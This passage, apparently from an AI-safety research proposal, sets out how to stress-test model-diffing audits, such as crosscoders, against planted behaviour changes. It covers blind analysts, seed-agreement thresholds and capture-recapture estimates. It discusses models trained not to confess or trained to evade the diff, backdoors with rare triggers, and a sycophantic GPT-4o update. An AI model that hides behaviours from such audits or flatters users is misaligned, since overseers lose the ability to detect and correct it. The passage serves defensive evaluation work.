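| Planted changes of varied kind and strength | The method works only on obvious changes | Partly done. AuditBench had 14 behaviours, but didn't test crosscoders. |
| Many harmlessly retrained pairs | Frequent false alarms | A first step. *Delta-Crosscoder* compared two identical copies. |
| Blind analysts | Analysts recognise an answer they already know | Done with AI agents for the activation difference lens |
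| Cut-offs fixed in advance | Researchers choose the cut-off that gives the right answer | Partly done. *Delta-Crosscoder* always took the top three features. |
| Output-only baselines | The diff adds nothing to a cheaper method | Done by Kocher and colleagues for the activation difference lens |
| Steering or ablation (removing a feature) | The feature accompanies the change but doesn't cause it | Done by Anthropic for Sonnet 4.5, with random features as controls |
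| Repeated dictionary seeds | One lucky or unlucky run decides the result | Done by Jiralerspong and Bricken, with five seeds on artificial data and three on one real pair |
| Models of the size released | Results from small models don't carry over | Partly done. Anthropic used a production model, but without a known answer. |
| Changes trained to be hard to see | The method works only if nothing is hidden | Partly done. AuditBench trained its models not to confess. |

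The study needs to grade the planted changes by strength, for example by whether the behaviour appears in one ordinary conversation in 10, 1,000 or 100,000. It could then report sensitivity at each level, and a developer could see the weakest change the method reliably finds. A single average would depend mostly on how many strong changes the first team happened to include. Severity needs its own scale, because a very rare behaviour can still be very harmful.

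The test has to include harmless versions as well as faulty ones, because analysts who know that every version has something wrong with it will usually find something. The analysts should also write down their conclusions before anyone tells them what, if anything, was planted. The success criterion in *Delta-Crosscoder* doesn't suit blind analysts, because only someone who already knows the planted change can apply it.

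The teams can test the descriptions on new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did. A language model could grade the descriptions to save time, but people would have to check a sample of the grades. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of their automatic ratings by hand.

The teams also need a rule for combining results from different dictionary seeds. Suppose each independent run finds a real change half the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With five runs, the overall detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on how many runs must agree.

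| Runs that must raise an alarm | Real changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 81% | 2% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.1% |

A developer looking for leads might accept the first rule, while one deciding whether to block a release might prefer the second. If researchers choose the rule after seeing the results, they can make either sensitivity or specificity look good.

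Model size is a problem because the studies that tested diffs against known changes used small models. The ten models in *Delta-Crosscoder* had between 1 and 9 billion weights. For Sonnet 4.5, a production model, nobody had a complete list of what training had changed, so Anthropic couldn't calculate how much its diff missed. A developer could plant known changes in copies of its own production model and measure how many the diff misses.

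Training a model not to confess hides a behaviour from people who ask about it, but not necessarily from a diff. A stricter test would train the model against the diff itself, penalising it whenever the diff reveals the change, much as Davari and colleagues trained classifiers to manipulate CKA.

This stricter test is useful even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a flaw in the training data causes a serious change every time, and the developer retrains with a new seed whenever the diff raises an alarm. If the diff has an independent 10% chance of missing the change on each attempt, there is a 52% chance that it will miss the change at least once in seven attempts. The developer would have to find and fix the cause of an alarm rather than retrain until the alarm went away.

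### Objections

The study would take a lot of compute and labor. With 120 pairs and five seeds, a developer would train 600 dictionaries. If each pair needed the 200 million tokens that *Delta-Crosscoder* used, both models in the pair would have to process them. That adds up to 24 billion tokens per side, even if the five dictionaries for each pair reused the same activations. Analysts would then have to read the results.

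A developer could avoid some of this work. A method that misses 26% of changes has a 95% chance of at least one miss in the first ten cases, so the developer could drop a weak method early. A developer that only wants leads could stop after about a dozen cases. If the developer uses the diff to excuse versions from tests, the time saved might eventually make up for the time spent on the study, since the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. But the developer would have to repeat at least part of the study after a major change to the model's architecture or to the diffing method.

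A more serious objection is that planted changes may not resemble accidental ones, especially if the training data had a single theme. The first team should therefore plant its changes within a full round of ordinary training.

It could also include real accidents. OpenAI presumably still has the versions from before and after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and could test whether a diff would have pointed to the problem. That case is too famous for human analysts or AI agents to be blind to it, so less well-known failures would be better.

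Even then, researchers can't sample from changes nobody has imagined. They should specify what the result covers, such as "changes in honesty that affect at least one conversation in 1,000". The result could then support skipping some honesty tests, but not tests for other risks.

The last objection is that real releases have no known list of differences to check a diff against. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to use indirect scores for real models for this reason. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't show whether a real difference went unnoticed, and that the methods they studied haven't been stress-tested enough to serve as audits on their own.

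A developer could record what each diff showed before a release and compare it with the problems found afterwards. The EU code already calls for developers to monitor released models and report serious incidents. But if 2% of versions have a serious change, collecting 59 such changes would take about 3,000 releases.

Using two different methods can give a rough estimate sooner. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose a diff finds 20 real differences, an output comparison finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The output comparison found half of the diff's 20, so its 15 are probably about half of all the differences, or about 30 in total. Together the two methods found 25, so about five are still missing. This assumes that the methods miss differences independently. Both would probably miss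 a backdoor with a rare trigger, and the true number would be higher.

A developer could also occasionally add a version with a planted change to the queue of real candidates, without telling the reviewers, and withdraw it before release. This would test the reviewers as well as the method, including whether they still read the lists of features as carefully after reviewing many of them.
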